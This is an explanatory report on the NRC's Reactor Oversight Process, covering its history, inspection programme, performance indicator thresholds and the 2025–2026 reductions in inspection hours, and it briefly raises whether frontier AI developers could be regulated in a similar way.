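# The NRC's Reactor Oversight Process: how inspection findings set the regulator's response, and whether AI developers could be overseen the same way

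## What the Reactor Oversight Process is and what it replaced

The Reactor Oversight Process is how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspects the country's operating nuclear power plants, rates their safety and security, and decides how closely to watch each one. It began in April 2000. NRC inspectors look for failings at a plant, and the company that runs it reports a set of numbers every quarter. Each failing and number receives a colour, from Green through White and Yellow to Red. The colours largely determine what the NRC does next, from routine inspection up to an order to shut down.

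The scheme depends on a method, specific to reactors, for estimating how much a given fault adds to the chance of an accident. There is no agreed measure of this kind for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and any attempt to oversee them in the same way has to address that first.

### The regulator, the licensee and the seven cornerstones

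Congress created the NRC through the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. Its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, had both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power. Doubts about that double role led Congress to split it and give the NRC responsibility for safety regulation, according to *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026). The NRC writes the requirements for the design and operation of plants, licenses and inspects them, and can order one to close, but it doesn't build or run them. The company that holds the NRC licence to operate a reactor, called the licensee, has primary responsibility for safety. The NRC's inspectors see only a sample of what goes on at a plant.

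The NRC sorts what it wants from a licensee into three broad areas, which are divided into seven "cornerstones". It assesses every plant in each cornerstone. The descriptions below follow the NRC's *Reactor Oversight* (2000), a plain-language guide published the year the process was launched.

| Performance area | Cornerstone | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | Initiating events | Few events that upset the plant and call on its safety systems |
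| Reactor safety | Mitigating systems | Safety equipment that works when such an event happens |
| Reactor safety | Barrier integrity | Sound fuel rods, reactor vessel and piping, and containment building |
| Reactor safety | Emergency preparedness | Plant staff who can carry out the emergency plan |
| Radiation safety | Occupational radiation safety | Low doses to workers |
| Radiation safety | Public radiation safety | Releases within federal limits during normal operation |
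| Safeguards | Security (originally "physical protection") | Defence against sabotage and intrusion |

The first four cornerstones follow the order of an accident. An event disrupts the plant, the equipment meant to handle it fails, the barriers around the radioactive material give way, and the emergency plan is the public's last protection. The other three cover harm that can occur without a reactor accident or that someone causes deliberately.

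The NRC's staff identified three "cross-cutting" areas: human performance, workers' willingness to raise concerns, and the licensee's ability to find and fix its own problems. These areas have no cornerstones of their own. The staff regarded weaknesses in them as root causes that would generally show up as problems in the cornerstones.

### Core damage frequency

Probabilistic risk assessment models a plant to estimate how often combinations of failures would lead to an accident. Analysts begin with an initiating event, such as a broken cooling pipe, and estimate how many times a year to expect it. They then draw an event tree, which branches at each safety system according to whether the system works or fails. A fault tree traces a system's failure back to its parts, such as a stuck valve or a signal that doesn't arrive. Each path through the event tree is an accident sequence, and some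 end in damage to the reactor's fuel. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, analysts multiply the frequency of the initiating event by the probability of the failures that follow it. They add up the results for all the sequences that end in fuel damage to get the core damage frequency, which is the estimated number of such accidents per year.

Lochbaum (2016), in *PRA Nuclear Power Safety*, a post for the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group, works through one sequence with deliberately inflated numbers. The pumps that normally feed water to a reactor stop. Five other pump systems might supply enough water to keep the core cool, and their chances of failing to do so are 95, 26, 12, 32 and 28 per cent. Any one of them is enough, so the core suffers damage only if all five fail:

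0.95 × 0.26 × 0.12 × 0.32 × 0.28 ≈ 0.0027, or roughly 0.3 per cent.

Suppose the normal water supply fails once every ten years on average (a figure invented for this example). This sequence then adds 0.1 × 0.0027, or 0.00027 per year, to the core damage frequency, which is one accident in about 3,800 years.

If the third system is out of service, its chance of failure rises from 12 to 100 per cent, and the chance of core damage after a loss of feedwater rises more than eightfold, from 0.27 to 2.2 per cent. If instead the second system's success rate falls from 74 to 65 per cent, the chance of core damage rises only to 0.36 per cent. An inspector might write up either fault, but the model gives a reason for treating the first as far more serious. The NRC grades many of its inspection findings by this kind of comparison.

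Actual estimates are much lower. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, an NRC report (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), gives figures for US boiling water reactors of about 4 to about 80 core damage accidents per million years of reactor operation. These are averages, so a plant expected to lose outside power 0.05 times a year will not lose it at regular 20-year intervals.

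Critics have asked whether the estimates are too low. After the Fukushima accidents of 2011, several researchers divided the number of reactor accidents worldwide by the years of reactor operation and got between 100 and 2,000 accidents per million years. Siu and colleagues answer that this count treats all reactors as alike, regardless of design or site, and ignores the improvements that followed each accident. Their objection to the count is fair, but it does not prove the models right. They also concede that a model can omit accident sequences because nobody knew enough to include them. The oversight process relies more on how much a fault adds to a plant's estimated risk than on the plant's total. This reduces the problem but does not remove it, because a fault that matters only in a missing sequence will look harmless.

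Core damage frequency doesn't apply to every cornerstone. It is little use for assessing a worker's radiation dose or a gap in a fence, so the NRC had to devise other ways to grade problems in radiation safety, emergency preparedness and security.

### Letter grades, SALP and the Watch List

The NRC rated plants for more than twenty years before it adopted the Reactor Oversight Process. In the 1970s it gave them letter grades from A to C. Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, was getting Bs shortly before one of its reactors melted down in March 1979, according to Lochbaum (2016), in *Reactor Oversight Process*. After the accident, the NRC shifted much of its attention from licensing new reactors to overseeing existing ones, and in 1980 it introduced the Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance (SALP). Every 12 to 24 months, NRC staff reviewed each plant and scored it 1, 2 or 3 in several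 areas. In later years these were operations, maintenance, engineering and plant support. Lochbaum mocks the scale because even the worst score, 3, meant "acceptable".

In 1985 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost its feedwater, and the NRC responded by adding a second system alongside the first. Its senior managers met regularly to review each plant's record and put the plants that worried them on a "Watch List". In a third review, held every six months, the NRC planned inspections and identified plants in decline.

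The Watch List was the most damaging part for licensees. A licensee on it usually faced a meeting with the Commissioners who head the agency and a shutdown of one or two years, at a cost of perhaps $250 million to $500 million, and the listing drew investors' attention. The NRC's *Reactor oversight process basis document* (2024), the agency's official account of how the present system came about, acknowledges that no fixed threshold determined which plants went on the list. Panels of managers reviewed the data for plants in their own region, regional administrators could override the outcome, and decisions sometimes failed to match the data. Treatment differed greatly from one region to another.

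A study of the senior managers' meetings that the Commission ordered in 1996 provides some evidence for this. The consultants, Arthur Andersen, found ten plants that were not on the list although their performance figures resembled those of plants that were. Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), reported the finding in 1997, in a passage that appears in UCS's *Effects of Nuclear Non-Regulation; Including Fire Protection* (2013).

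Licensees thought the NRC was too harsh. A group of utilities hired the consultants Towers Perrin in 1994, and 41 per cent of the plant employees surveyed reported retribution from the NRC for not going along with its requests. That figure deserves some suspicion because the utilities paid for the study and their own staff answered the survey. But Longstreth and colleagues note that the NRC's inspector general confirmed part of the criticism a year later, finding that inspectors lacked a clear idea of how to concentrate on what mattered most for safety.

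GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1997) concluded that the NRC had not pressed some licensees hard enough to fix long-standing problems and had relied heavily on their assurances that they would. The Dresden plant in Illinois spent nearly eight of SALP's last ten years on the Watch List. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Growing Nuclear Safety Problems Expand NRC's Watch List* (1997) reported that the list held 14 reactors by March 1997, the most in about ten years.

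The two complaints are compatible, because when no rule fixes when the regulator must act, its managers can respond harshly to a small matter at one plant and wait years to act at another.

### SECY-99-007 and the launch

In March 1998 the NRC's staff proposed to fix the old system by scoring inspection findings and adding up the points. The Commissioners disliked both the scoring and the idea of colour-coded ratings, though colours came back later. The industry's trade body, the Nuclear Energy Institute, proposed a different plan based on measurable indicators, each with a threshold. Around the time of a Senate hearing in July, Senator Pete Domenici threatened to cut the NRC's budget by a third unless it changed its approach. The NRC suspended SALP that year, and in the autumn it held a four-day public workshop where staff, industry and the public broadly agreed on principles.

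The design that followed is set out in SECY-99-007, *Recommendations for Reactor Oversight Process Improvements* (Travers, 1999), dated 8 January. "SECY" is the label for papers that the staff send to the Commissioners. William Travers, the NRC's chief of staff operations, told them that the agency's actions were at times "neither scrutable nor predictable" and that its reviews duplicated one another. He proposed setting thresholds in advance. Every plant would get the same minimum of inspection however well it performed, and would get more only when a result crossed a threshold. Fines and citations would not count towards a plant's rating, though the problems behind them would.

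Travers wrote that some judgement would remain, because plants are complicated and differ from one another. His staff had also tested the proposed indicators on plants that the NRC had already rated. The indicators generally distinguished poor plants from superior ones but did less well with those in the middle. Some plants had been rated poor because of design faults that no indicator measured, so inspectors would have to find those faults.

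Public comments on the paper raised the question of what would happen to a licensee with many small problems, none serious enough to cross a threshold. *Recommendations for Reactor Oversight Process Improvements (Follow-up to SECY-99-007)* (Travers, 1999), sent that March, reported that NRC researchers were looking into ways to judge the combined risk of such problems. In June the Commissioners approved the overall design and told the staff to drop that research. The new process would thus weigh problems mainly by how serious each one was, and much less by how many there were.

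The NRC tested the process at thirteen reactors on nine sites between May and November 1999, and the Commissioners approved it for the whole country on 28 March 2000. Official papers differ on whether it started on 1 April 2000 (King 2026, *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*) or 2 April (the NRC's basis document). The nationwide process covered 103 reactors.

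### How the parts fit together

NRC inspectors carry out the baseline inspection programme, which every plant receives, while the licensee calculates its performance indicators and reports them each quarter. The inspectors then decide whether anything they saw amounts to a performance deficiency, meaning a failure to meet a requirement or standard that the licensee could reasonably have foreseen and corrected. A deficiency that is "more than minor" becomes a finding. NRC staff grade each finding through the significance determination process and each indicator by comparing it with fixed thresholds. These grades place the plant in one of the five columns of a table called the Action Matrix. The column determines the NRC's response, including any supplemental inspection beyond the baseline.

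The NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process* (2016), a public brochure, calls inspection findings and performance indicators "two distinct inputs". They are combined only in the Action Matrix, so a bad inspection does not worsen a plant's indicators. Each indicator comes from the licensee's own data, such as a count of unplanned shutdowns. In the second quarter of 2016, a fourth unplanned shutdown turned that indicator White at Salem Unit 2 in New Jersey, and it would have done so whatever inspectors thought of the plant. Inspectors can also record a serious finding about a pump at a plant whose indicators are all Green.

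The confusion probably arises because inspectors verify that the licensee has collected and reported its indicator data correctly. They also concentrate on matters that the indicators measure badly or not at all. The designers also meant a White finding and a White indicator to carry the same weight, so that the Action Matrix could count them together.

### Why the NRC rewrote the process in 2025 and 2026

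Pressure for lighter oversight helped to create the process, and reducing unnecessary burden on licensees was one of its four stated aims in 2000. The recent changes have two legal sources. The first is section 507 of the ADVANCE Act of 2024, a law to speed the deployment of nuclear power, which required the NRC to report to Congress on specific improvements to its oversight and inspection programmes. The agency put a first set of changes into effect on 1 July 2025 and sent its report nine days later. The second is Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on 23 May 2025 and which directed a wholesale revision of the NRC's regulations. Section 5(g) of the order directed the agency to revise the Reactor Oversight Process and its reactor security rules to reduce unnecessary burdens and respond to "credible risks".

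King's paper of February 2026 asked the Commissioners to approve a second, larger set of changes. These would raise the bar for what counts as a finding and, together with the earlier changes, cut direct inspection hours by 38 per cent. The staff kept the three areas and the seven cornerstones. Their main argument for inspecting less was that plants now perform better. Since 2020, the yearly number of sudden reactor shutdowns has averaged about half that of the first five years of the process, despite a slight recent rise. This improvement took place under the fuller inspection programme, so the figures cannot show whether it would last with less inspection.

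## Inspecting the plant: resident and regional inspectors

Two groups of NRC employees carry out the baseline inspections. Resident inspectors work full time at one site and follow the plant's daily operation. Regional inspectors are specialists in subjects such as engineering, radiation protection or security, who travel from an NRC regional office for particular inspections. The cuts of 2025 and 2026 affected both groups, but the regional specialists more. Much of the argument about the cuts is about what a visiting team can find that a resident would miss.

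### A resident inspector's routine

Under the NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), the manual chapter in force since 1 July 2026, a site with one or two reactors has two resident inspectors and a site with three reactors has three. At least one of them, or a qualified substitute, should be there every working day. NRC inspectors must also spend at least 50 hours a year at each site at night, at weekends or on holidays, to see whether the licensee's staff meet the same standards at all hours. They vary the timing so the licensee can't predict it.

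Residents stay informed through what the NRC calls "plant status" work. They tour the plant, read the control room logs, find out what jobs the licensee has planned, and go through the corrective action programme, the licensee's system for recording and fixing problems. The NRC's *Risk-Informed Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), an appendix to the same manual chapter, does not count this time as direct inspection, so the yearly totals below leave it out. Plant status work mainly helps residents decide what to inspect.

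Suppose the licensee takes one of two emergency cooling pumps out of service for repair. The plant now depends on the other pump, so that is the one to inspect. In an equipment walkdown, the resident follows the system through the plant and checks that its valves, switches and power supplies are set correctly. The resident can also check whether the licensee has worked out how much risk the repair adds and is keeping other important equipment in service in the meantime. If a technician then finds a crack in the second pump, the licensee has to decide whether that pump could still do its job in an accident. The resident examines the reasoning behind this decision, which is called an "operability determination". In the NRC's planning example, residents at a two-reactor site review 19 to 25 such decisions a year for the systems that respond to accidents.

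Residents are usually the first NRC staff to look into an event. After a simple reactor shutdown, they check whether any safety equipment failed or an operator made a mistake. After something more serious, they pass the details to the agency's risk analysts, who estimate the conditional core damage probability, which is the chance that the event would have damaged the core, given everything that had failed. NRC managers weigh that estimate alongside fixed criteria when they decide whether to send a special inspection team or one of two larger kinds of team. They can send a team whether or not the licensee was at fault.

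### What the regional specialists inspect

Regional inspectors have spent the most time on engineering. Under the programme that began in January 2023, each site received one comprehensive engineering inspection every four years, with a team of six and a budget of 490 hours, and three narrower ones of 210 hours each. That comes to 1,120 hours over four years, or 280 a year, which King puts at about a quarter of all direct inspection in reactor safety. The teams look for design faults that a resident on a tour would be unlikely to notice. For example, a pump may start in every monthly test but deliver too little water in an accident because an engineer made a calculation error years ago.

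Radiation specialists visit during refuelling outages to inspect the work that carries the greatest radiation hazard. They also carry out three other inspections every three years, one of them off site using only documents. Emergency preparedness specialists observe the licensee's emergency exercises and check its alert systems, staffing and emergency plan, now on a two-year cycle. Security specialists inspect guards, barriers and computer systems, and test the site's defences with mock attacks.

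The baseline programme is meant to pick up signs of poor performance, and it leaves finding the root cause to the licensee and to supplemental inspections. Inspectors report only failings, because the NRC has no objective criteria for judging good performance. A report with no findings therefore shows the public little more than that the inspectors found nothing wrong in their sample.

### How a procedure sets samples and hours

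Each inspection follows a written procedure that sets how many "samples" the inspectors must complete. A sample is one item or activity, such as a repair, a room or an operability determination. The NRC's *Maintenance Risk Assessments and Emergent Work Control* (2026), in force since September, requires at least 10 samples a year at a one-reactor site and 12 at a two-reactor site. It budgets 65 to 115 hours for one reactor and 75 to 125 for two, but only for planning. The inspection is complete once inspectors finish the required samples, however many hours that takes.

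Until 1 July 2025, the regions normally aimed for an average number of samples, between the procedure's minimum and maximum. Since then they have aimed for the minimum. Inspectors may do more if the equipment is especially important to risk or the licensee's performance justifies it.

The NRC uses risk information to decide which areas to inspect, how often to inspect them, how many samples to take and how long to spend. Inspectors then use it to pick the individual items to inspect. They can consult a risk summary drawn from the NRC's own model of the plant, and ask the risk analysts in their regional office. The manual calls the result a "smart" sample rather than a random one. The NRC reasons that a licensee whose staff deal properly with the most important items probably has sound working methods.

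This makes good use of limited time, but it has drawbacks. Unlike a random sample, a smart sample can't show how common faults are in the plant as a whole. A licensee may also take the most care over the equipment that inspectors are most likely to choose. Gaps in the risk model also affect which equipment inspectors choose. The NRC warns that risk rankings can understate the importance of passive parts, which do their job without moving or switching on, and may give no direct insight into hazards from outside the plant. It tells inspectors not to rely on the rankings alone.

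Fire protection inspections show how the agency sets the number of samples. Inspectors examine fire areas, the sections into which fire barriers divide a plant. The old procedure called for 16 to 24 samples, and King's staff proposed 12 to 20. They acknowledged that fires inside the plant contribute significantly to core damage frequency across the current fleet. They based the reduction on past findings, licensees' performance, and inspectors' experience of how many fire areas at a plant were worth visiting. They also suggested combining the inspection with an equipment walkdown where possible. If the old average was 20 samples, the midpoint of the range, a site that gets the new minimum of 12 has 40 per cent fewer. The published ranges suggest a smaller reduction because they do not show the move from average to minimum.

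### Baseline hours before and after the 2026 revision

The baseline programme required about 2,165 hours of direct inspection per site each year when it began in 2000. The requirement had fallen to 2,018 hours (King also gives 2,012, for a site with two pressurised water reactors) by February 2026, when the staff proposed reducing it to 1,245.

| Inspection area | Hours a year before | Staff proposal | Change |
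|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 | −30% |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 | −56% |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 | −36% |
| Security | 287 | 149 | −48% |
| Indicator checks, problem resolution and event follow-up | 327 | 165 | −49% |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 | −38% |

The staff pointed out that the hours had hardly changed between 2000 and their proposal. Commissioner Bradley Crowell called this somewhat misleading. *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014* shows that yearly hours rose to a peak of nearly 2,400 between 2007 and 2012 and then fell. The NRC had therefore already been cutting hours for more than a decade. The table also compares average hours under the old programme with minimum hours under the new one, so the real fall will be smaller wherever inspectors do more than the minimum.

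On 25 March 2026 the Commissioners approved the proposal with two large changes, which *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026) set out for the staff. The staff had wanted to replace the four-year engineering cycle with one 175-hour team inspection every year. The Commissioners approved a 175-hour inspection every three years instead. The staff had also wanted to abolish the team that visited every two years to check how well a licensee finds and fixes its own problems. The Commissioners kept the team but cut it from four members to two, reduced its visits to one every three years, and limited it to examining the corrective action programme.

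The agency's manual gives hours for each procedure but no new overall total, which can be estimated from the parts. *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, a set of slides by NRC engineers Obadina and Siwy, puts the engineering inspection at about 58 hours a year, down from 175, and the problem-resolution team inspection at 35. The final procedure for the latter, the NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2026), in force since 1 September, allows only 64 to 81 hours per visit, or 21 to 27 a year. The NRC's *Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) sets security at 161 hours, 12 more than the staff's table. Subtracting the 117 hours cut from engineering from 1,245, then adding about 21 for problem resolution and 12 for security, gives roughly 1,160 hours. That is 42 per cent below the old 2,018 and less than half of the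 peak that Crowell cites. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, published after the vote, still gives the cut as 38 per cent.

### Why the residents stay and what they take over

King's staff started from the assumption that every operating plant would keep at least two resident inspectors, because someone on site every day can see problems early, respond to events quickly and check the licensee's account independently. That assumption applies only to today's large reactors; the NRC has not yet decided whether smaller, newer designs need residents at all.

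The proposal reduced the residents' own baseline work by a net 232 hours a year. The staff planned for residents to spend 40 to 80 of those hours helping with the engineering inspection and about 60 on work in emergency preparedness, security, reactor operator retraining and spent fuel storage. Residents would also serve as a reserve for supplemental inspections and short-staffed sites. The regions used to provide that reserve, but the staff expected them to have fewer people. Since the engineering team now comes only every three years, residents will probably spend less time helping with its inspection than the staff planned.

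Two Commissioners doubted that inspectors can change roles so easily. In *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014* (2026), Marzano worried that residents will take on too much and have too few specialists to call on. Crowell doubted that short courses could replace experience, either for residents or for regional inspectors, whom the NRC wants to move into licensing work as its priorities shift from oversight to new reactors. The Commission ordered training for residents in the areas they take over, which should help with routine checks but is less likely to produce someone who can find an error in a design calculation.

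### What the team inspections find

King's staff counted ten years of findings under the problem-resolution team's procedure to justify abolishing the team. There were 972, more than under any other procedure. Twelve were White, and none of those came from the visits the team made every two years. Inspectors were more likely to make serious findings in their daily work or when following up a particular problem.

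The count is weaker evidence than it looks. With only twelve White findings, the team may have made none of them by chance, and King doesn't say how many of the 972 findings the team made, so we can't tell how likely that is. If it made a tenth of them, and its findings were as likely as any others to be White, the chance that it would have none of the twelve is 0.9¹², or 28 per cent. If it made a third, the chance is below 1 per cent.

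Crowell objected that the count misrepresents the team's purpose. The team judges whether the licensee's system for catching problems works, and a sound system stops faults from growing into White findings. Crowell also thought the team mattered more now because the NRC was raising the threshold for a finding at the same time. Some failings that inspectors used to publish will appear only in the licensee's own records, and someone from outside the site should read them. *Commissioner Wright's Comments on SECY-26-0014* added that a visiting team brings a fresh perspective. Marzano and Commissioner Douglas Weaver also voted to keep the team in its smaller form, one of six alternatives the staff had listed in the NRC's *Other Options Considered for the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program Revision*.

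The Commission cut engineering inspections much further than its staff had asked. The Chairman, Ho Nieh, proposed the three-year interval, and Wright supported it. Weaver accepted in *Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014* that these inspections catch hidden faults before they become dangerous, but thought them costly for both the NRC and the licensees. Weaver proposed two years of the revised inspection before the longer interval began. Crowell and Marzano wanted to keep a yearly inspection.

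Marzano gave the best reason for caution, which is that most engineering findings are Green because the inspectors are looking for equipment that is close to failing. The benefit appears only when an accident begins and the equipment has to work. An NRC working group had reached a similar view some years earlier. The group found that most findings from engineering inspections were Green, though several were White or even Yellow, and that the inspections revealed faults that routine checks would have missed (Nuclear Plant Journal, 2019).

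King's own list of disadvantages includes slower detection of early signs of decline and the risk that inspectors will miss some latent faults without large teams and deep reviews of a plant's design. The staff wrote this about a plan for 175 hours of engineering inspection a year, and the Commission adopted a third of that.

There will be little evidence on the question for some time. The NRC had planned to review the 2023 engineering programme after its first four-year cycle, but it replaced the programme before then and dropped the review. A new review will follow 24 months after the new inspections begin. If the NRC spreads those inspections evenly over three years, about a third of sites will not have had one by then. A fall in engineering findings would also be hard to interpret, since it could mean that plants have fewer faults or that inspectors are finding fewer of them.

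### The move to licensee-led security exercises

Since 1991 the NRC has run "force-on-force" exercises, in which a mock attacking force tries to reach vital equipment and the plant's guards try to stop it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 it increased their frequency from once every eight years to once every three. In February 2026 the staff proposed to keep two exercises in each three-year inspection and let licensees take a larger part in planning them. On 3 April the Commissioners went further and decided that the NRC will stop leading exercises by 2028, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). After that the licensee will conduct a single exercise while NRC staff observe.

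The NRC will still choose the target inside the plant, but the licensee will help plan the mock attack, including some of the ways attackers break in. Jeremy Groom, the acting head of the NRC's reactor office, argued that this will make the exercises more realistic because licensees know their own buildings best. The agency is also dropping the outcome labels "effective", "ineffective" and "indeterminate". Groom said the labels had encouraged both sides to think about winning instead of learning.

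A licensee knows where its plant is weak, but it also benefits from a successful defence, and the approved plan gives it influence over how hard the test will be. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) objected to the loss of independent testing and noted that Congress had required the programme after the 2001 attacks. In E&E News' *US nuclear regulator defends end of post-9/11 security posture*, Nieh replied to critics that nuclear plants are among the best protected industrial sites in the country and probably not the most attractive target. Nieh may be right, but the evidence for how well the plants' guards perform comes partly from exercises that the NRC itself ran.

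The mock attack now accounts for 60 of the 161 yearly security inspection hours. Another 64 go to an inspection of security performance, 21 to cybersecurity and 16 to security operations. The performance and operations inspections replaced eight of the eleven older security procedures.

### Keeping inspectors objective

A resident may work beside the same managers for years, so the NRC has rules to limit the effect on the resident's judgement. Manual Chapter 0102 covers the objectivity of inspectors at licensee sites, and in August 2026 the NRC (2026) still listed the version of 18 March 2025 as current. Under the main inspection chapter, a resident may stay at one site for at most ten years, including any time after a promotion there. The head of the reactor office must approve extensions beyond the summer after the tenth year. The limit was tighter in 1998, when NRC managers were applying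 a seven-year policy.

A resident inspector who has left a site should not normally return to it. A regional administrator may allow a return after the inspector has spent at least four years in other posts, and must record the reasons. The administrator should consider whether other candidates are available, whether the licensee's senior managers have changed and whether the inspector can still be objective.

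Inspectors may not recommend a contractor to a licensee that asks for help with an NRC-regulated problem, because federal ethics rules forbid employees from using their position to endorse a business. They can point the licensee to a trade directory, a professional society or another licensee that has solved a similar problem. If there is an immediate danger to health and safety, they may name qualified consultants, with their managers' approval and a written justification afterwards.

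The NRC also limits how far checks by others can replace its own. Inspectors use a licensee's self-assessments to decide where to look, but never to shorten a baseline inspection. But if a visiting team from the International Atomic Energy Agency reviews the plant, the NRC makes a one-time reduction of 25 or 50 per cent in the baseline procedures that the review overlaps.

Rules on postings and endorsements can't give a resident inspector a newcomer's view of the plant. That is why Crowell wanted the problem-resolution team to consist of inspectors from outside the site. Regional visits of every kind have also provided an outside view as a side benefit. With fewer of these visits, the NRC depends more on the judgement of the two or three people stationed at each plant.

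## Reporting and checking performance indicators

Every licensee collects data for the same set of performance indicators and sends them to the NRC about 21 days after each quarter ends, according to the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), the manual chapter on rating plants. The limit was 14 days until licensees in the 1999 trial asked for more time to get the figures right. Reporting is formally voluntary, as the title of the NRC's *Voluntary Submission of Performance Indicator Data* (2000) indicates, but federal rules require any information a licensee gives the agency to be complete and accurate.

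The rules for calculating the indicators are in NEI 99-02, a guideline that the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) publishes and produces jointly with the NRC. Revision 8 has applied since 1 January 2025, according to the NRC's *Performance Indicator Guidance*. When a licensee and an inspector disagree about what counts, the NRC and the industry settle the question at a public meeting. Their answers, known as FAQs, go into the next revision. NEI (2024) counted more than 50 FAQs since the previous revision in 2013.

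### The indicators and their thresholds

The thresholds below come from the NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024), in force since January 2025. Unless the table gives another period, each figure covers the past four quarters.

| Cornerstone | Indicator | White | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiating events | Unplanned scrams per 7,000 critical hours | > 3.0 | > 6.0 | > 25.0 |
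| Initiating events | Unplanned scrams with complications | > 1 | None | None |
| Initiating events | Unplanned power changes of over 20% per 7,000 critical hours | > 6 | None | None |
| Mitigating systems | Safety system functional failures | > 6 (boiling water) or > 5 (pressurised water) | None | None |
| Mitigating systems | Mitigating system performance index, for each of five systems (12 quarters) | > 1 per million years, or too many component failures | > 10 per million years | > 100 per million years |
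| Barrier integrity | Radioactivity in reactor coolant, as a share of the licence limit (monthly maximum) | > 50% | > 100% | None |
| Barrier integrity | Coolant leakage, as a share of the licence limit (monthly maximum) | > 50% | > 100% | None |
| Emergency preparedness | Correct and timely decisions in drills and real events (8 quarters) | < 90% | < 70% | None |
| Emergency preparedness | Key emergency staff who took part in a drill or event (8 quarters) | < 80% | < 60% | None |
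| Emergency preparedness | Long losses of emergency facilities or equipment without a substitute (1 quarter) | 1 or more | 3 or more | None |
| Occupational radiation safety | Lapses in controlling high-radiation areas, and unintended exposures | > 2 | > 5 | None |
| Public radiation safety | Releases above set dose values | > 1 | > 3 | None |

There is also a security indicator, but the NRC withholds its description and results so as not to help an attacker.

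A scram is a sudden shutdown of the reactor, whether an operator or an automatic system triggers it. The first indicator in the table covers unplanned scrams that happen while the reactor is "critical", meaning that it is sustaining a nuclear chain reaction. The licensee calculates

scrams in the past four quarters × 7,000 ÷ critical hours in the past four quarters.

The 7,000 hours represent a year of operation at 80 per cent of capacity. If a reactor was critical for 8,000 hours, three scrams give a rate of 2.6, which is Green, and four give 3.5, which is White. Seven scrams would reach Yellow and 29 would reach Red. A reactor that spent longer shut down can reach White with fewer scrams, since three in 6,000 critical hours also give 3.5.

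The jump from 6 to 25 comes from how the designers set the thresholds. For White, they took each plant's worst recorded value and chose a threshold that would have left about 95 per cent of plants Green. For Yellow and Red, analysts raised the scram rate in a sample of risk models until core damage frequency rose by 10 accidents per million years of operation for Yellow and by 100 for Red. Most scrams add little risk, so the Red threshold is very high.

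Many of the other indicators have no such link to risk, and the designers relied on licence limits or judgement. For emergency drills, they used inspection reports from 1994 to 1997 to estimate that plant staff had got 51 of about 1,410 decisions wrong, a success rate of 96 per cent. They counted a decision as right if the inspectors had not criticised it. They took the square root of the success rate, about 9.7, as the standard deviation, subtracted it from the success rate and rounded the result up to 90 per cent.

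The NRC concedes that this may not be rigorous. The agency expected one plant to make roughly 120 decisions in two years. If those decisions are independent, the usual formula gives a standard deviation of only 1.8 percentage points. A plant whose staff made mistakes 8 per cent of the time, twice the average rate, would normally stay Green.

Scrams drop out of the calculation after a year, so a White indicator can turn Green whether or not the licensee has fixed the cause. Under the current manual chapter, the NRC then opens a White "parallel finding", which stays in place until the licensee passes a supplemental inspection. NEI opposed this change when the staff were planning it. In NEI's letter to the NRC, *Proposed SECY on ROP Enhancement*, Uhle (2019) argued that a return to Green is itself objective evidence that the added risk has gone. This argument is more convincing for an indicator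 of equipment condition than for a count of past events.

### The mitigating system performance index

The mitigating system performance index estimates how much the recent condition of a safety system has added to a plant's core damage frequency. Licensees calculate it separately for emergency power, high-pressure water injection, heat removal, residual heat removal (which cools the fuel after shutdown) and the cooling water that supports other equipment.

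Two things make a safety system less useful. It may be out of service for repair or testing, which is unavailability, or it may fail when the plant calls on it, which is unreliability. The licensee compares each with an industry baseline and gives each difference a weight from the plant's own risk model. The weight is the core damage frequency with that equipment failed, minus the frequency with it working. In simplified form, the index is the sum, over all the monitored equipment in the system, of

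weight × (actual unavailability − baseline) + weight × (actual unreliability − baseline).

For example, a hypothetical emergency generator has a weight of 50 accidents per million years. It was out of service 2.5 per cent of the time, against a baseline of 1 per cent, which adds 0.015 × 50 = 0.75. Its estimated chance of failing on demand was 1.3 per cent, against a baseline of 0.5 per cent, which adds 0.008 × 50 = 0.4. The total is 1.15 accidents per million years, just over the White threshold. At a plant with more backup power, the weight might be 10, so the same generator record would give 0.23 and the index would be Green.

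A Red index means more than 100 additional accidents per million years, which is more than the entire estimated core damage frequency of any US boiling water reactor in Siu and colleagues' range. The formula also lets good reliability make up for poor availability. A separate limit on failures of one type of component turns the index White even when the total is low.

The index replaced simpler unavailability indicators in April 2006. According to an NRC report on the change, the older indicators had the same thresholds at every plant regardless of risk. They could also count one fault several times when the loss of a support system disabled other systems. The new index measures risk better, but it depends on the quality of each plant's model. A licensee can also change the index's colour by revising the model or modifying the plant.

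### What the 86 per cent fall shows

Indicators worse than Green have become rare. King reports that their average yearly number was 86 per cent lower in 2015–2024 than in 2000–2014. Uhle counted 33 White indicators in 2006–2010, 23 in 2011–2015 and five from 2016 to early 2019. In the first quarter of 2019, only two of the 98 operating reactors had an indicator that was not Green, and 99.9 per cent of all values were Green.

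Both King's staff and NEI take this as a sign that plants have improved. King credits better maintenance, plant modifications and fewer single faults that can shut a reactor down. Other records support this view. Scrams have halved, and the NRC's separate count of events that came closer to core damage has fallen by about 60 per cent. Scrams are hard to hide because the resident inspector will know about them the same day.

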